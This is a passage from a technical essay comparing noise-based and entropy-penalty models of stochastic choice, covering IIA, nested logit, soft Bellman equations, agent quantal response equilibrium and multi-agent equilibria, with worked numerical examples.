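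The logarithmic penalty has the opposite effect. Fudenberg and colleagues consider one option worth 1 and n options worth 0. At n = 1, the better option is 1.62 times as likely as the worse one, but at n = 10 it is only 1.10 times as likely as each of the others. Under softmax at λ = 1, the ratio would be 2.72 for any n. An agent with the logarithmic penalty therefore discriminates less between options when there are more of them, which may describe a person with limited attention better than softmax does.

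With the quadratic penalty, the agent can drop an option by giving it zero probability. At the maximum, Q(a) − p(a) is the same for all options in use. With A and B alone, their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. After D arrives, the probabilities are 0.6 for D, 0.4 for A and 0 for B. The slope of p²/2 is zero at p = 0, so putting a small amount of probability on a poor option brings no gain to offset its lower payoff. Softmax never drops an option because the entropy penalty is infinitely steep at p = 0.

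Researchers in reinforcement learning know the quadratic case as sparsemax. It belongs to a family based on Tsallis entropy,

$$H_q(p)=\frac{1}{q-1}\Big(1-\sum_a p(a)^q\Big)$$

which becomes Shannon entropy as q approaches 1 and gives sparsemax at q = 2. Pitis measured how far members of this family depart from IIA by fixing two options at 1 and 0 and drawing the payoffs of the others at random from between −3 and 3, 500 times for each q. With either five or ten options in total, the log odds between the two fixed options stayed constant only at q = 1.

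Giving some actions zero probability can be useful when an agent has thousands of actions and most are bad. But the agent then stops trying those actions, so it can't discover that it has underestimated one of them. Zero probabilities also conflict with the usual definition of quantal response, which requires every action to have positive probability. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses that definition, but its own equilibrium concept allows any strictly convex penalty, with negative entropy as a common example.

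### Every noise has a penalty, but not the reverse

For a fixed set of options, every sufficiently smooth noise model has a matching convex penalty, which Fosgerau and colleagues call a generalised entropy. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) proved an earlier result of this kind in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*.

The matching penalty need not be separable, meaning a sum of one term per option. Fudenberg and colleagues demonstrate this with normal shocks. Let x be an option worth 1.13 and y an option worth 0. In a menu with two options like x and one like y, the agent chooses each x with probability 0.4526 and y with probability 0.0949. In a menu with one x and six options like y, the probability of x rises to 0.4574 and that of each y falls to 0.0904. A separable penalty can't produce this pattern. Under such a penalty, changing the menu affects the remaining options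 only through the multiplier on the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, so the probabilities of x and y would have to move in the same direction.

Some penalties don't match any noise distribution. With two options, every penalty that leads to smooth choice probabilities matches one, because any probability that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 with the payoff difference is the distribution function of some noise. With three options, a penalty can make two of them complements, so that raising one's payoff also raises the other's probability. For example, suppose that A, B and C are all worth 0, and the objective contains an entropy bonus at α = 1 and a penalty on any gap between P(A) and P(B) that is heavy enough to keep the two practically equal. All three probabilities are then 1/3. If B's payoff rises to 1, the agent chooses B more often and must also choose A more often, so P(A) rises to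 0.384. No noise model can produce this increase, because raising B's payoff while the shocks stay the same can make B beat A more often but can never help A.

Mai and Jaillet (2020), in *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, prove that the inclusion is strict whenever there are at least three actions, and they extend it to sequences of decisions. They also describe what noise models lack. Every concave bonus corresponds to shocks whose distribution is not fixed, but is always the most favourable one in some set. For instance, if each shock has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and nothing else about the shocks is fixed, the bonus is

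$$\sigma\sum_a\sqrt{p(a)(1-p(a))}$$

As the payoffs change, the most favourable distribution can change too, which allows patterns that a single distribution can't produce.

Even separable penalties can fall outside the noise models. Fudenberg and colleagues take the penalty −log p and options w, x, y and z, worth −1, 3, 0 and 0. When only w and x are available, P(w) is 0.191. Adding y lowers P(w) by 0.014, to 0.177, and then adding z lowers it by another 0.016, to 0.161. In a noise model, adding z lowers P(w) only through cases in which w would otherwise have won. There are fewer of these cases once y is present, so adding z can't lower P(w) by more than it would have without y. Since y and z have the same payoff, adding z without y would have lowered P(w) by 0.014, so a noise model can't produce the drop of 0.016.

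### How much behaviour can noise explain?

Flexible noise models make quantal response equilibrium (QRE) difficult to test. Haile and colleagues prove that, in any finite game where players choose simultaneously, any set of strategies that gives every action a positive probability is a QRE for some distribution of shocks. This holds even if each player's shocks must be independent across actions, or if they must have the same distribution for every action but may be correlated.

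Their proof for two actions and correlated shocks is short. Suppose that, given how the opponents actually play, action 1 is worth 0 and action 2 is worth 1, yet the player chooses action 1 90% of the time. Let the shock to action 2 be uniform between −10 and 10. The shock to action 1 is that number plus 2, minus 20 if the result is above 10. This moves the number two units around a circle, so both shocks have the same uniform distribution, with mean zero. In 90% of cases, the shock to action 1 is larger by 2, so the player chooses action 1 despite its lower payoff. In the other 10%, it is smaller by 18 and the player chooses action 2.

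Changing the size of the circle lets the model match a different frequency. In general, if the payoff gap is h, the step δ is larger than h, and the shocks range from −κ to κ, the player chooses the worse action with probability 1 − δ/(2κ), which can take any value between 0 and 1 as κ varies. Choosing the shocks this way for every player makes the observed strategies an equilibrium, because each player's frequencies are then the correct noisy response to everyone else's.

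A good fit in one game is therefore evidence for QRE only if the researcher restricts the noise in advance. The theorem also implies that, without such restrictions, the researcher can learn nothing about unknown payoffs from behaviour in one game.

In practice, almost all researchers who fit QRE to experiments assume independent, identically distributed shocks. The better action must then be the more likely one, which rules out the example above. Logit is more restrictive because only λ remains free once the payoffs are known, so the possible equilibria usually form a few curves within the much larger space of strategies. Haile and colleagues accept that these assumptions restrict the equilibria but warn that the strength of the restriction depends on the game. In a game with three actions per player that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, one action has almost no probability in any logit equilibrium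 above a certain precision. The remaining probability can split between the other two in almost any way that gives the Nash action at least half. Much weaker assumptions about the noise allow nearly the same set, so a good fit there is little evidence for logit in particular.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, respond by restricting behaviour instead of shocks. Under their conditions, every action has positive probability, probabilities change continuously with payoffs, an action becomes more likely when its own expected payoff rises, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. These conditions allow many rules besides logit but exclude a player who chooses the worse action 90% of the time.

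A stronger test compares behaviour across two games with the same actions. A researcher can rank a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs improved from the first game to the second. Haile and colleagues show that if the shocks have the same distribution in both games, the combined probability of the top action, the top two, and so on down the list can't fall. This holds for any distribution, including one with correlated shocks, so a failure would count against all models that keep the distribution fixed across the games. Existing results are mixed. Haile and colleagues report that one distribution of shocks explained how behaviour changed across versions of a bargaining-like game called the traveller's dilemma, but a formal test in auctions rejected a fixed distribution.

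### Near-duplicates

The best-known objection to IIA goes back to the economist Gerard Debreu in 1960. Suppose a commuter likes cars and red buses equally and takes each half the time. Blue buses are then added, identical to the red ones except in colour. Under IIA, the odds between the car and the red bus must stay even, and the two buses are equally good, so each option has probability 1/3. The predicted share of bus trips therefore rises from one half to two thirds. One would instead expect the commuter to keep taking the car half the time and split the other half between the two buses.

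In Pitis's version, a language model chooses among 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives each response a probability of 1/11, so the paraphrases together receive 91% and the eleventh response receives 9%. The eleventh would reach 50% only if its Q-value were higher than theirs by (log 10)/λ, which is 2.30 at λ = 1.

Both derivations of softmax explain the error. With noisy payoffs, each paraphrase has its own independent shock, so an answer with ten paraphrases gets ten chances to receive a large one. An entropy bonus rewards the agent as much for switching between paraphrases as for switching between answers that differ in meaning. The problem doesn't arise in Yellott's drinks example because every drink has the same number of copies.

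The failure can also affect the rewards used to train a language model. Pitis cites Xu and colleagues (2023), who found that reward models trained under the usual logit assumption can misrank responses when one category contains many near-duplicates.

Nested logit, which McFadden developed in the 1970s, deals with duplicates by grouping similar options into nests. Within nest k, the agent follows a logit rule with precision λ<sub>k</sub>. The nest as a whole has the log-sum-exp value

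$$V_k=\frac{1}{\lambda_k}\log\sum_{a\in k}e^{\lambda_kQ(a)}$$

and the agent chooses between nests by a logit rule with precision μ, so the probability of nest k is proportional to exp(μV<sub>k</sub>). If μ = λ<sub>k</sub> for every nest, this is ordinary softmax. If μ is smaller, similar options compete mainly with each other.

Put the ten paraphrases in one nest and the different response in another, and let all the Q-values be 0. The first nest has weight 10<sup>μ/λ<sub>k</sub></sup> and the second has weight 1:

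| μ/λ<sub>k</sub> | Probability of some paraphrase | Probability of the different response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.240 |
| 0.1 | 0.557 | 0.443 |
| close to 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Nested logit still has both a noise and a penalty behind it. In the noise version, options in the same nest have correlated shocks. The penalty version follows from applying the entropy formula for log-sum-exp twice, once within each nest and once between nests. The agent then maximises

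$$\sum_a p(a)Q(a)+\frac{1}{\mu}H(\text{nests})+\sum_k P_k\frac{1}{\lambda_k}H(\text{options within }k)$$

where P<sub>k</sub> is the probability of nest k. Randomising between different answers earns 1/μ per unit of entropy, and randomising between paraphrases earns only 1/λ<sub>k</sub>. The equivalence between noise and penalties therefore survives the loss of IIA, although the formula is no longer softmax.

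Nested logit requires the modeler to decide which options belong together. Pitis suggests checking whether the log odds between two actions change when other actions are added or removed. This test shows whether independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails, but it doesn't identify the right nests. IIA is also useful to designers because they can add an action to a softmax agent without changing the odds between existing ones. Nested logit keeps this property within each nest.

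### Reference policies and continuous actions

A designer can also correct for duplicates with a reference policy p<sub>0</sub>, by replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from it, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Expanding the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives

$$\sum_a p(a)Q(a)-\frac1\lambda\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}=\sum_a p(a)\Big[Q(a)+\frac1\lambda\log p_0(a)\Big]+\frac1\lambda H(p)$$

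This is an ordinary entropy-regularised problem in which each payoff has shifted by (1/λ) log p<sub>0</sub>(a). The shift multiplies each option's softmax weight by its reference probability, so e<sup>λQ(a)</sup> becomes p<sub>0</sub>(a)e<sup>λQ(a)</sup>. Mai and Jaillet point out that Gumbel shocks with shifted rewards give the same policy. (They print the shift as −p<sub>0</sub>(a)/λ, but the expansion above shows that it should be (1/λ) log p<sub>0</sub>(a).)

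For the 11 responses, a reference policy that gives probability 1/2 to the different response and 1/20 to each of the ten paraphrases restores an even split between the different response and the paraphrases as a group when all the responses are equally good. As with nests, the designer must know which responses are duplicates.

The reference policy can also outweigh the payoffs. For example, let's say A, B and C are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, their reference probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and λ = 1. The agent then chooses C 65% of the time, although it is the worst option. An option with a reference probability of zero is never chosen, however good it is. A researcher who may choose the reference policy freely can reproduce any observed probabilities P in a single decision by setting p<sub>0</sub>(a) proportional to P(a)e<sup>−λQ(a)</sup>, much as unrestricted shocks can explain any behaviour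 in Haile and colleagues' theorem.

With continuous actions, the designer has to choose something like a reference policy. Softmax gives a probability density proportional to exp(λQ(a)), and a density only has meaning relative to a base measure, which assigns a size to each range of actions. Suppose a robot can move at any speed from 0 to 2, and all speeds are equally good. If the designer describes actions by their speed, the maximum-entropy policy is uniform over speeds, and the robot moves slower than 1 half of the time. If the designer describes them by the square of the speed, which is proportional to kinetic energy, the policy is uniform from 0 to 4, and the robot moves slower than 1 only a quarter of the time.

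Both descriptions have the same rewards and possible movements, but high speeds take up a larger share of the action space in the second, just as adding paraphrases gives one answer a larger share of the options. Pitis notes that soft actor-critic measures the size of a set of actions by ordinary length, area or volume in whatever coordinates describe them, so the choice of coordinates is part of the objective.

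## Does the equivalence hold when one choice leads to another?

The equivalence holds if the value of acting now includes the entropy bonuses, or the payoff shocks, that the agent expects from its later choices. Both maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and John Rust's economic model of people who plan ahead include these terms, so the two give the same policy. Agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE), the usual extension of quantal response equilibrium to sequential games, counts only the payoffs of later choices. Its choice probabilities therefore differ from those of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, even with only one player.

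A small decision tree shows the difference. An agent can stop and receive 0.5, or continue. If it continues, a fair coin sends it to one of two states, and in either state it chooses between two actions worth 0. There is no discounting, and λ = 1. An exact maximiser would stop, because continuing never pays anything. A logit agent stops with probability e<sup>0.5</sup>/(e<sup>0.5</sup> + e<sup>v</sup>), where v is the value it puts on continuing, and there are at least three ways to work out v:

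| How the agent values continuing | v | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Later payoffs only (AQRE) | 0 | 0.622 |
| Later payoffs and entropy (maximum-entropy learning) | log 2 = 0.693 | 0.452 |
| Logit choice among complete plans | log 4 = 1.386 | 0.292 |

### The soft Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the largest total of discounted rewards and entropy bonuses that an agent can expect from state s onwards. If the agent takes action a and then behaves optimally, it can expect

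$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The current policy affects the total only through the average of these Q-values and the current entropy bonus. The agent therefore chooses probabilities p(a) to maximise Σ p(a)Q(s, a) + αH(p), which is the single-decision problem from before. The solution is the softmax policy, and the maximum is the log-sum-exp value. Using that value for V(s′) gives the soft Bellman equation:

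$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s',a')/\alpha\big)$$

The ordinary Bellman equation uses the largest Q(s′, a′) instead of the log-sum-exp value, and the soft equation approaches it as α falls to zero.

In the tree, each state after the coin has a value of log(1 + 1) = 0.693, so continuing is worth 0.693, compared with 0.5 for stopping, and the agent continues 55% of the time. With ten worthless actions in each state instead of two, continuing would be worth log 10 = 2.303 and the agent would continue 86% of the time. Duplicate options therefore distort earlier choices as well as the choice in which they appear.

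### A fresh shock at every step

In Rust's dynamic discrete choice model, the agent sees the state s and a Gumbel shock ε(a) for every action at each step. It receives r(s, a) + ε(a) for the action it takes, with no entropy bonus. The researcher sees only the state and the action. Each step's shocks are independent of those at earlier steps and have no direct effect on the next state.

Let V̄(s) be the agent's expected value in state s before it sees that step's shocks. Once it has seen them, it picks the action with the largest value of

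$$r(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar V(s')$$

Everything here except ε(a) is a fixed number, which we can call Q(s, a). The agent then chooses the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a), as in a single decision, so its choice probabilities follow the logit rule. If the shocks have mean zero, the expected maximum is the log-sum-exp value, so V̄(s) = (1/λ) log Σ exp(λQ(s, a)). Substituting this into the definition of Q gives the soft Bellman equation with α = 1/λ.

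*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the full proof. The equation has only one solution, so the two models have the same Q-values and policy and produce any sequence of states and actions with the same probability. Rust published the equation in 1988, long before reinforcement learning researchers adopted it.

Rawat and Rust split each Q-value into a part from ordinary rewards and a part from future shocks. In the tree, the value of continuing comes entirely from future shocks. The agent expects to take whichever of the two zero-reward actions has the larger shock, and the larger of two mean-zero shocks averages 0.693.

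The proof assumes that shocks are drawn independently each period. If they were correlated over time, the agent could use today's shocks to predict tomorrow's, and its Q-values would depend on today's shocks. Rawat and Rust call independence over time a restrictive assumption that economists make to keep the computation manageable.

The mean of the shocks can also matter. Kang studies a problem that never ends, so every action leads to another choice, and shows that a non-zero mean adds the same constant to every Q-value, which leaves the policy unchanged. For uncentred shocks with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this constant is 5.2. In the tree, only continuing leads to another choice, so uncentred shocks would add their mean of 0.577 to the value of continuing and nothing to the value of stopping. This would lower the probability of stopping from 0.452 to 0.316. In a problem that can end, the shocks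 must therefore have mean zero for the match with maximum-entropy learning to hold.

### Later selves as other players

In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, McKelvey and Palfrey instead apply QRE to the agent normal form of a game, which treats each decision point as a separate player. The players created from one original player all share that player's payoffs, but each makes its own noisy choice.

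Let q(h, a) be the player's expected total payoff from taking action a at decision point h, given how everyone, including the player, will choose afterwards. In the logit version of AQRE, every decision point satisfies

$$\pi(a\mid h)=\frac{\exp(\lambda\,q(h,a))}{\sum_b\exp(\lambda\,q(h,b))}$$

No entropy or shock from a later decision enters q. With one player, the values satisfy

$$q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,q(s',a')$$

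Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, identify this as the fixed point of a reinforcement learning algorithm called expected SARSA when its policy is softmax. The algorithm moves each Q-value towards the reward plus the discounted average of the next Q-values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The soft Bellman equation can take almost the same form:

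$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\big[Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big]$$

The only difference is the term −α log π(a′ | s′), whose average over a′ is the entropy bonus at the next state. AQRE omits this term, so in the tree continuing has value 0 and the agent stops with probability 0.622, no matter how many worthless actions follow the coin.

In the bus engine example, the two methods give similar results at α = 0.1, where AQRE replaces a high-mileage engine 92% of the time and maximum-entropy learning 90%. At α = 1, AQRE replaces it 52% of the time and maximum-entropy learning 49%, so the more likely action differs. Under maximum-entropy learning, the nearly even choice at high mileage earns a bonus of 0.69 per period, compared with 0.55 at low mileage, so keeping the old engine leads to more of the larger bonuses.

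The meaning of the randomness, which made no difference to the probabilities in a single decision, therefore changes behaviour when decisions follow one another. Suppose an agent at λ = 1 can stop for 0.5 or move on to a choice between 1 and 0. The value it should put on moving on depends on why it will choose randomly later:

| Reason for the later randomness | Value of moving on | Probability of stopping |
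|---|---|---|
| Misjudged payoffs | 0.731 | 0.442 |
| Costly computation, uniform default | 0.620 | 0.470 |
| Private tastes or an entropy bonus | 1.313 | 0.307 |

AQRE fits an agent that makes mistakes, knows how often it will make them, and gets nothing from them except the resulting payoffs. The soft Bellman equation fits an agent that will benefit from its later shocks or bonuses. The middle row describes Ortega and Braun's agent, which is penalized for moving away from uniform choice. Matějka and McKay's agent, which is penalized for acquiring information, is harder to extend to a sequence of choices. Rawat and Rust point out that its beliefs would have to become part of the state, because what it learns at one step can help it at the next.

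AQRE also predicts, unusually, that choices can depend on how a game is described. If the coin is removed from the tree, continuing leads to a single choice between actions a and b, both worth 0. The agent could instead choose once among stopping, a and b. The invariance principle in game theory holds that merging two moves this way should make no difference. Maximum-entropy learning satisfies this principle, giving a probability of stopping of 0.452 in both versions. AQRE gives 0.622 with two moves and 0.452 with one. McKelvey and Palfrey report that this kind of prediction matches some of the findings of Schotter and colleagues, who in 1994 had people play games that differed only in such ways. This is some evidence that people do not count later randomness as a benefit, although other theories might also explain why the presentation of a game matters.

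### Logit choice among complete plans

A third approach applies the logit rule once, before the first move, to complete plans. A plan says what the agent will do in every situation it might face. In the tree there are five:

- stop
- continue, then take the first action in both states
- continue, then take the second action in both states
- continue, then take the first action after heads and the second after tails
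- continue, then take the second action after heads and the first after tails

The four plans that continue are each worth 0, so the agent stops with probability e<sup>0.5</sup>/(e<sup>0.5</sup> + 4) = 0.292. Equivalently, each plan has its own Gumbel shock, and the agent sees all five shocks before it moves. The plans that continue are near-duplicates, because any two that prescribe the same action after heads have the same result whenever the coin lands heads.

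These are reduced plans, which leave out instructions for states that the agent's own earlier choices rule out. The probabilities from the logit rule over plans depend on which plans the modeller counts as different. If "stop" also had to specify an action for each state after the coin, there would be four copies of it, and the probability of stopping would rise to 4e<sup>0.5</sup>/(4e<sup>0.5</sup> + 4) = 0.622. That figure equals the AQRE probability only because all the later actions are worth the same.

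The agent that chooses among reduced plans also maximises an expected payoff plus an entropy bonus, where the entropy is that of its distribution over plans. Sokota and colleagues use a form of this bonus, due to work by Ling, Fang and Kolter in 2018, that needs only the policy at each decision point h:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}]+\alpha\sum_h x(h)\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid h))$$

Here x(h) is the probability that the agent takes all of its own actions on the way to h, leaving out the probabilities of chance events. Game theorists call the sum a dilated entropy (or its negative, depending on the sign convention).

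The formula holds because the entropy of a random plan is the entropy of its first action plus the average entropy of the rest of the plan. After "continue", the rest consists of an action for heads and an action for tails. For given probabilities in each state, the joint entropy of these two actions is largest when the agent picks them independently, and it then equals the sum of their entropies. The bonus for continuing is therefore log 2 + log 2 = log 4.

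Maximum-entropy learning gives each state's entropy a weight equal to the full probability of reaching it, including chance. It counts half of each log 2, because the agent will face only one of the two states. Without the coin there is only one later state, both methods count log 2, and both stop with probability 0.452. They agree in the same way in any one-player problem without chance or discounting. In such a problem the softmax policy can be written as π(a | s) = exp(λ[r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)]), where V is zero once the problem has ended. Multiplying these probabilities along a path from the start s<sub>0</sub> cancels every V except the first:

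$$P(\text{path})=\exp\big(\lambda\,[\text{total reward}-V(s_0)]\big)$$

This is the logit rule over paths, and without chance each reduced plan leads to exactly one path.

Under the logit rule over plans, the probability of reaching a state also affects how carefully the agent chooses there. Suppose a state comes up 1% of the time after the agent continues, and its two actions are worth 1 and 0. AQRE and maximum-entropy learning both take the better action there with probability 0.731. The logit rule over plans takes it with probability 0.5025, because the action changes the expected payoff of the whole plan by only 0.01. That rule might describe someone who writes instructions in advance and gives little thought to unlikely cases, but it poorly describes someone who can see which state has come up.

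IIA at each state fixes the odds between two actions. The path formula also bears on whether the odds between two whole paths stay the same when other paths disappear, which Pitis leaves open. In the tree without the coin, the odds of stopping against continuing and taking a are 1.65 under maximum-entropy learning, whether or not b is available. With the coin, the odds of stopping against continuing, getting heads and taking the first action are 3.30, but they fall to 2.33 if the second action after heads disappears. So IIA at each state does not guarantee IIA for paths when chance is involved. AQRE lacks IIA for paths even without chance, since removing b lowers the odds of stopping against continuing and taking a from 3.30 to 1.65.

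### One solution or several?

The soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution if the discount factor γ is below 1. If two tables of Q-values differ by at most Δ in any entry, then in each state their sums of exponentials differ by a factor of at most e<sup>λΔ</sup>, so their log-sum-exp values differ by at most Δ. The equation averages these values over next states and multiplies the result by γ. One update therefore shrinks the largest difference between the tables to at most γΔ, which makes the update a contraction. Repeated updates from any starting table converge to the same solution, and at γ = 0.9 the largest error falls below 1% of its original size after 44 updates.

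Averaging Q-values by their softmax probabilities has no such guarantee. If m is the average in some state, its slope with respect to one Q-value is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial Q(a)}=\pi(a)\big[1+\lambda\,(Q(a)-m)\big]$$

This slope can be greater than 1, because a rise in the best option's value both raises its payoff and makes the agent choose it more often. For options worth 2.4 and 0 at λ = 1, the slope for the better option is 1.10. Multiplying by a discount factor of 0.99 still leaves 1.09, so an update can enlarge an error.

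One state is enough to produce several solutions. Suppose that at each step an agent can stop and get nothing more, or continue, which earns 0.2 and brings it back to the same choice. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, the equation for expected SARSA has three solutions:

| Value of continuing | Probability of continuing | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.531 | 0.630 | 0.334 |
| 2.646 | 0.934 | 2.471 |
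| 20.000 | almost 1 | 20.000 |

An agent that expects to stop soon sees little value in continuing, so it stops soon, while one that expects to continue for a long time has good reason to continue now. The agent's present and future selves therefore face a coordination problem, as separate players might. Updates that start with all values at zero lead to the solution in the first row, where the agent earns less than 2% of what it could. Raising λ from 1.4 to 1.5 removes this poor solution, and the reward reached from the same starting point jumps from 0.56 to 20. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution at λ = 1, the one near 20.

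A finite tree with one player avoids this problem, because the last choices have fixed payoffs and the modeller can work backwards from them. Kavosh Asadi and Michael Littman drew attention to the problem in reinforcement learning in 2016. They proposed replacing the softmax average with an operator called mellowmax:

$$\frac1\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_a e^{\lambda Q(a)}\Big)$$

This value equals the log-sum-exp value minus (log n)/λ, so updates that use it are also contractions. Ortega and Braun's agent assigns this value to a choice when its default is uniform. In the stop-or-continue tree, having two worthless actions then adds no value, and the agent stops with probability 0.622.

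The soft Bellman equation can lack a finite solution when some actions make the future count for more than the present, as an investment might. Pitis gives an example with one state. A safe action earns 10 and halves the weight of everything afterwards, while a risky action loses 25 and doubles it. The best policy always takes the safe action and is worth 20. But a softmax policy sometimes takes the risky action, and below λ = 0.382 it does so often enough that the equation has no finite solution. Pitis rules out such cases with an axiom that the distant future must eventually stop mattering under every policy.

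### How much reward does the agent lose?

The reward lost to randomness has a simple upper limit. The maximum-entropy policy has the highest total of reward and bonuses, so its total is at least the reward of the best deterministic policy. Its bonuses add up to at most α(log n)/(1 − γ), because entropy is at most log n at each step. Subtracting them gives

$$\text{reward lost}\le\frac{\log n}{\lambda(1-\gamma)}$$

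For the bus engine at α = 0.1, the actual loss is 0.07, much smaller than the limit of 0.69, because the policy's entropy is far below log 2 at most steps.

The same limit holds for AQRE, though for a different reason. The softmax average of the Q-values is at most (log n)/λ below the largest Q-value, and adding up these losses over all future steps, with discounting, gives the same total.

Pitis's proof that reward never falls as precision rises works for the soft Bellman solution, because each policy maximises reward plus α times entropy for its own α. AQRE has no single objective of this kind, since every decision point maximises its own expected payoff and its own entropy bonus. Its reward can fall as λ rises. For example, let the agent stop for 6, or continue to a choice between one action worth 7 and 1,000 actions worth 0, with no discounting:

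| λ | Average payoff of the later choice | Expected reward, AQRE | Expected reward, maximum-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 5.88 | 1.88 |
| 1.0 | 3.66 | 5.79 | 4.04 |
| 1.1 | 4.82 | 5.75 | 5.04 |
| 1.2 | 5.71 | 5.88 | 5.77 |

At λ = 0.8, AQRE continues only 2.6% of the time, because the later choice has such a low expected reward. At λ = 1.1, that reward has risen to 4.82, which is still worse than stopping but close enough that the agent continues 21% of the time, so the expected loss is larger. The maximum-entropy policy's reward rises steadily with λ, but it is lower than AQRE's at every λ in the table, because the bonus for choosing among 1,001 actions makes the policy continue more often. So a policy whose reward never falls as λ rises can still earn less than another policy at the same λ.

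### Causal and trajectory entropy

Maximum-entropy learning counts only the randomness of the agent's own choices, each given what the agent knows when it makes the choice. This is the causal entropy of Ziebart's 2010 thesis. One could instead count the entropy of the whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions. Without discounting, it is

$$H(\text{trajectory})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t H(P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t))\Big]$$

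for a fixed starting state. The first sum is the causal entropy, and the second comes from chance. If nothing is left to chance, the second sum is zero and the two entropies are equal.

In the tree, an agent that receives a bonus for trajectory entropy gets log 2 for the coin and log 2 for its own choice, so it stops with probability 0.292. This matches the logit rule over plans only because the coin is fair. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, its entropy would be 0.325 and the agent would stop with probability 0.373, while the logit rule over plans would still give 0.292.

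Now suppose that only one action, worth 0, is available after the coin flip, so the agent has nothing left to decide. AQRE, maximum-entropy learning and the logit rule over plans all stop with probability 0.622. The agent with the trajectory bonus stops with probability 0.452, because it still gets a bonus of log 2 from the coin flip. It would favor the noisier of two environments with the same rewards and choices.

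Another shortcut makes the agent too optimistic when outcomes depend on chance, though it is correct otherwise. It gives every path a probability proportional to exp(λ × total reward) times the probability of its chance events. Suppose that λ = 1, stopping pays 0.5, and continuing leads to a fair coin flip that pays 2 or −2. The expected payoff of continuing is 0, so the probability of stopping should be 0.622. The shortcut gives continuing a weight of (e<sup>2</sup> + e<sup>−2</sup>)/2 = 3.762, which lowers the probability of stopping to 0.305. It also implies that an agent that continues wins 98% of the time, which no policy can achieve with a fair coin.

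### Why some papers treat the two as the same

Garrido-Merchán states that the sequential version of quantal response equilibrium reduces, with one player, to the soft Bellman operator. This update sets

$$V(s)\leftarrow\alpha\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big]/\alpha\Big)$$

The value on the left includes the entropy bonus at s, and the next update uses that value on the right, so the statement is true under the convention that a player's future value includes its future bonuses. If the player carries forward only its expected payoff, the result is AQRE. We can't determine which convention to use from a proof for a single decision, because there is no later value to carry forward.

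The terminology makes AQRE easy to confuse with the soft Bellman solution. Sokota and colleagues call a policy "soft optimal in the behavioral sense" if it maximises expected action value plus an entropy bonus at every decision point. With one player, this definition gives AQRE, not the soft Bellman solution, because the action values contain only rewards.

They use a separate name, MiniMaxEnt equilibrium, for the version that carries entropy forward in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The name is theirs, though earlier papers had studied the idea. Writing s<sub>1,t</sub> and s<sub>2,t</sub> for what each player knows at step t, the equilibrium solves

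$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_1+\alpha H(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s_{1,t}))-\alpha H(\pi_2(\cdot\mid s_{2,t}))\Big]$$

Each player receives a bonus for its own entropy and a penalty for the opponent's, which keeps the game zero-sum. If the opponent has only one action at every step, its entropy is zero and the problem becomes ordinary maximum-entropy learning.

The penalty changes the first player's choice if the coin in the tree is replaced with an opponent who chooses between two actions, both worth 0 to each player, after which the game ends. In AQRE, continuing is still worth 0, and the first player stops with probability 0.622. In a MiniMaxEnt equilibrium, the opponent receives a bonus of log 2 for choosing evenly, and the first player loses the same amount. Continuing is then worth −0.693 to the first player, who stops with probability 0.767. If each player received its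 own bonus but the opponent's bonus were not subtracted, the first player would again stop with probability 0.622, because it has no choices left after it continues.

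## What changes when several agents choose at once?

When several agents choose at once, a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) requires each agent's policy to be a softmax response to the other agents' policies. There may be more than one QRE, and agents that keep responding to each other may never converge to any of them.

### One response is not an equilibrium

In a zero-sum game from Garrido-Merchán, each player has two actions. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

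| | Column's first action | Column's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row's first action | 2 | −1 |
| Row's second action | −1 | 1 |

Let p and q be the probabilities that the row and column players choose their first actions. For the row player, the first action is worth 3q − 1 and the second 1 − 2q, a difference of 5q − 2. For the column player, the difference is 2 − 5p. A logit QRE solves both of these equations:

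$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\lambda(5q-2))},\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\lambda(2-5p))}$$

As in the two-location game, a policy trained against a fixed opponent need not be part of an equilibrium. At α = 1, a row agent trained against a column agent that always mixes evenly learns p = 0.622, the logit response to q = 0.5. But a column agent trained against that policy would learn q = 0.247, and p = 0.622 would no longer be optimal for the row agent. Each policy is the logit response to the other only at p = 0.489 and q = 0.391.

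### A Nash equilibrium with an entropy bonus

A logit QRE of a one-shot game is a Nash equilibrium of a modified game. In the modified game, each player chooses a mixed strategy π<sub>i</sub> and receives

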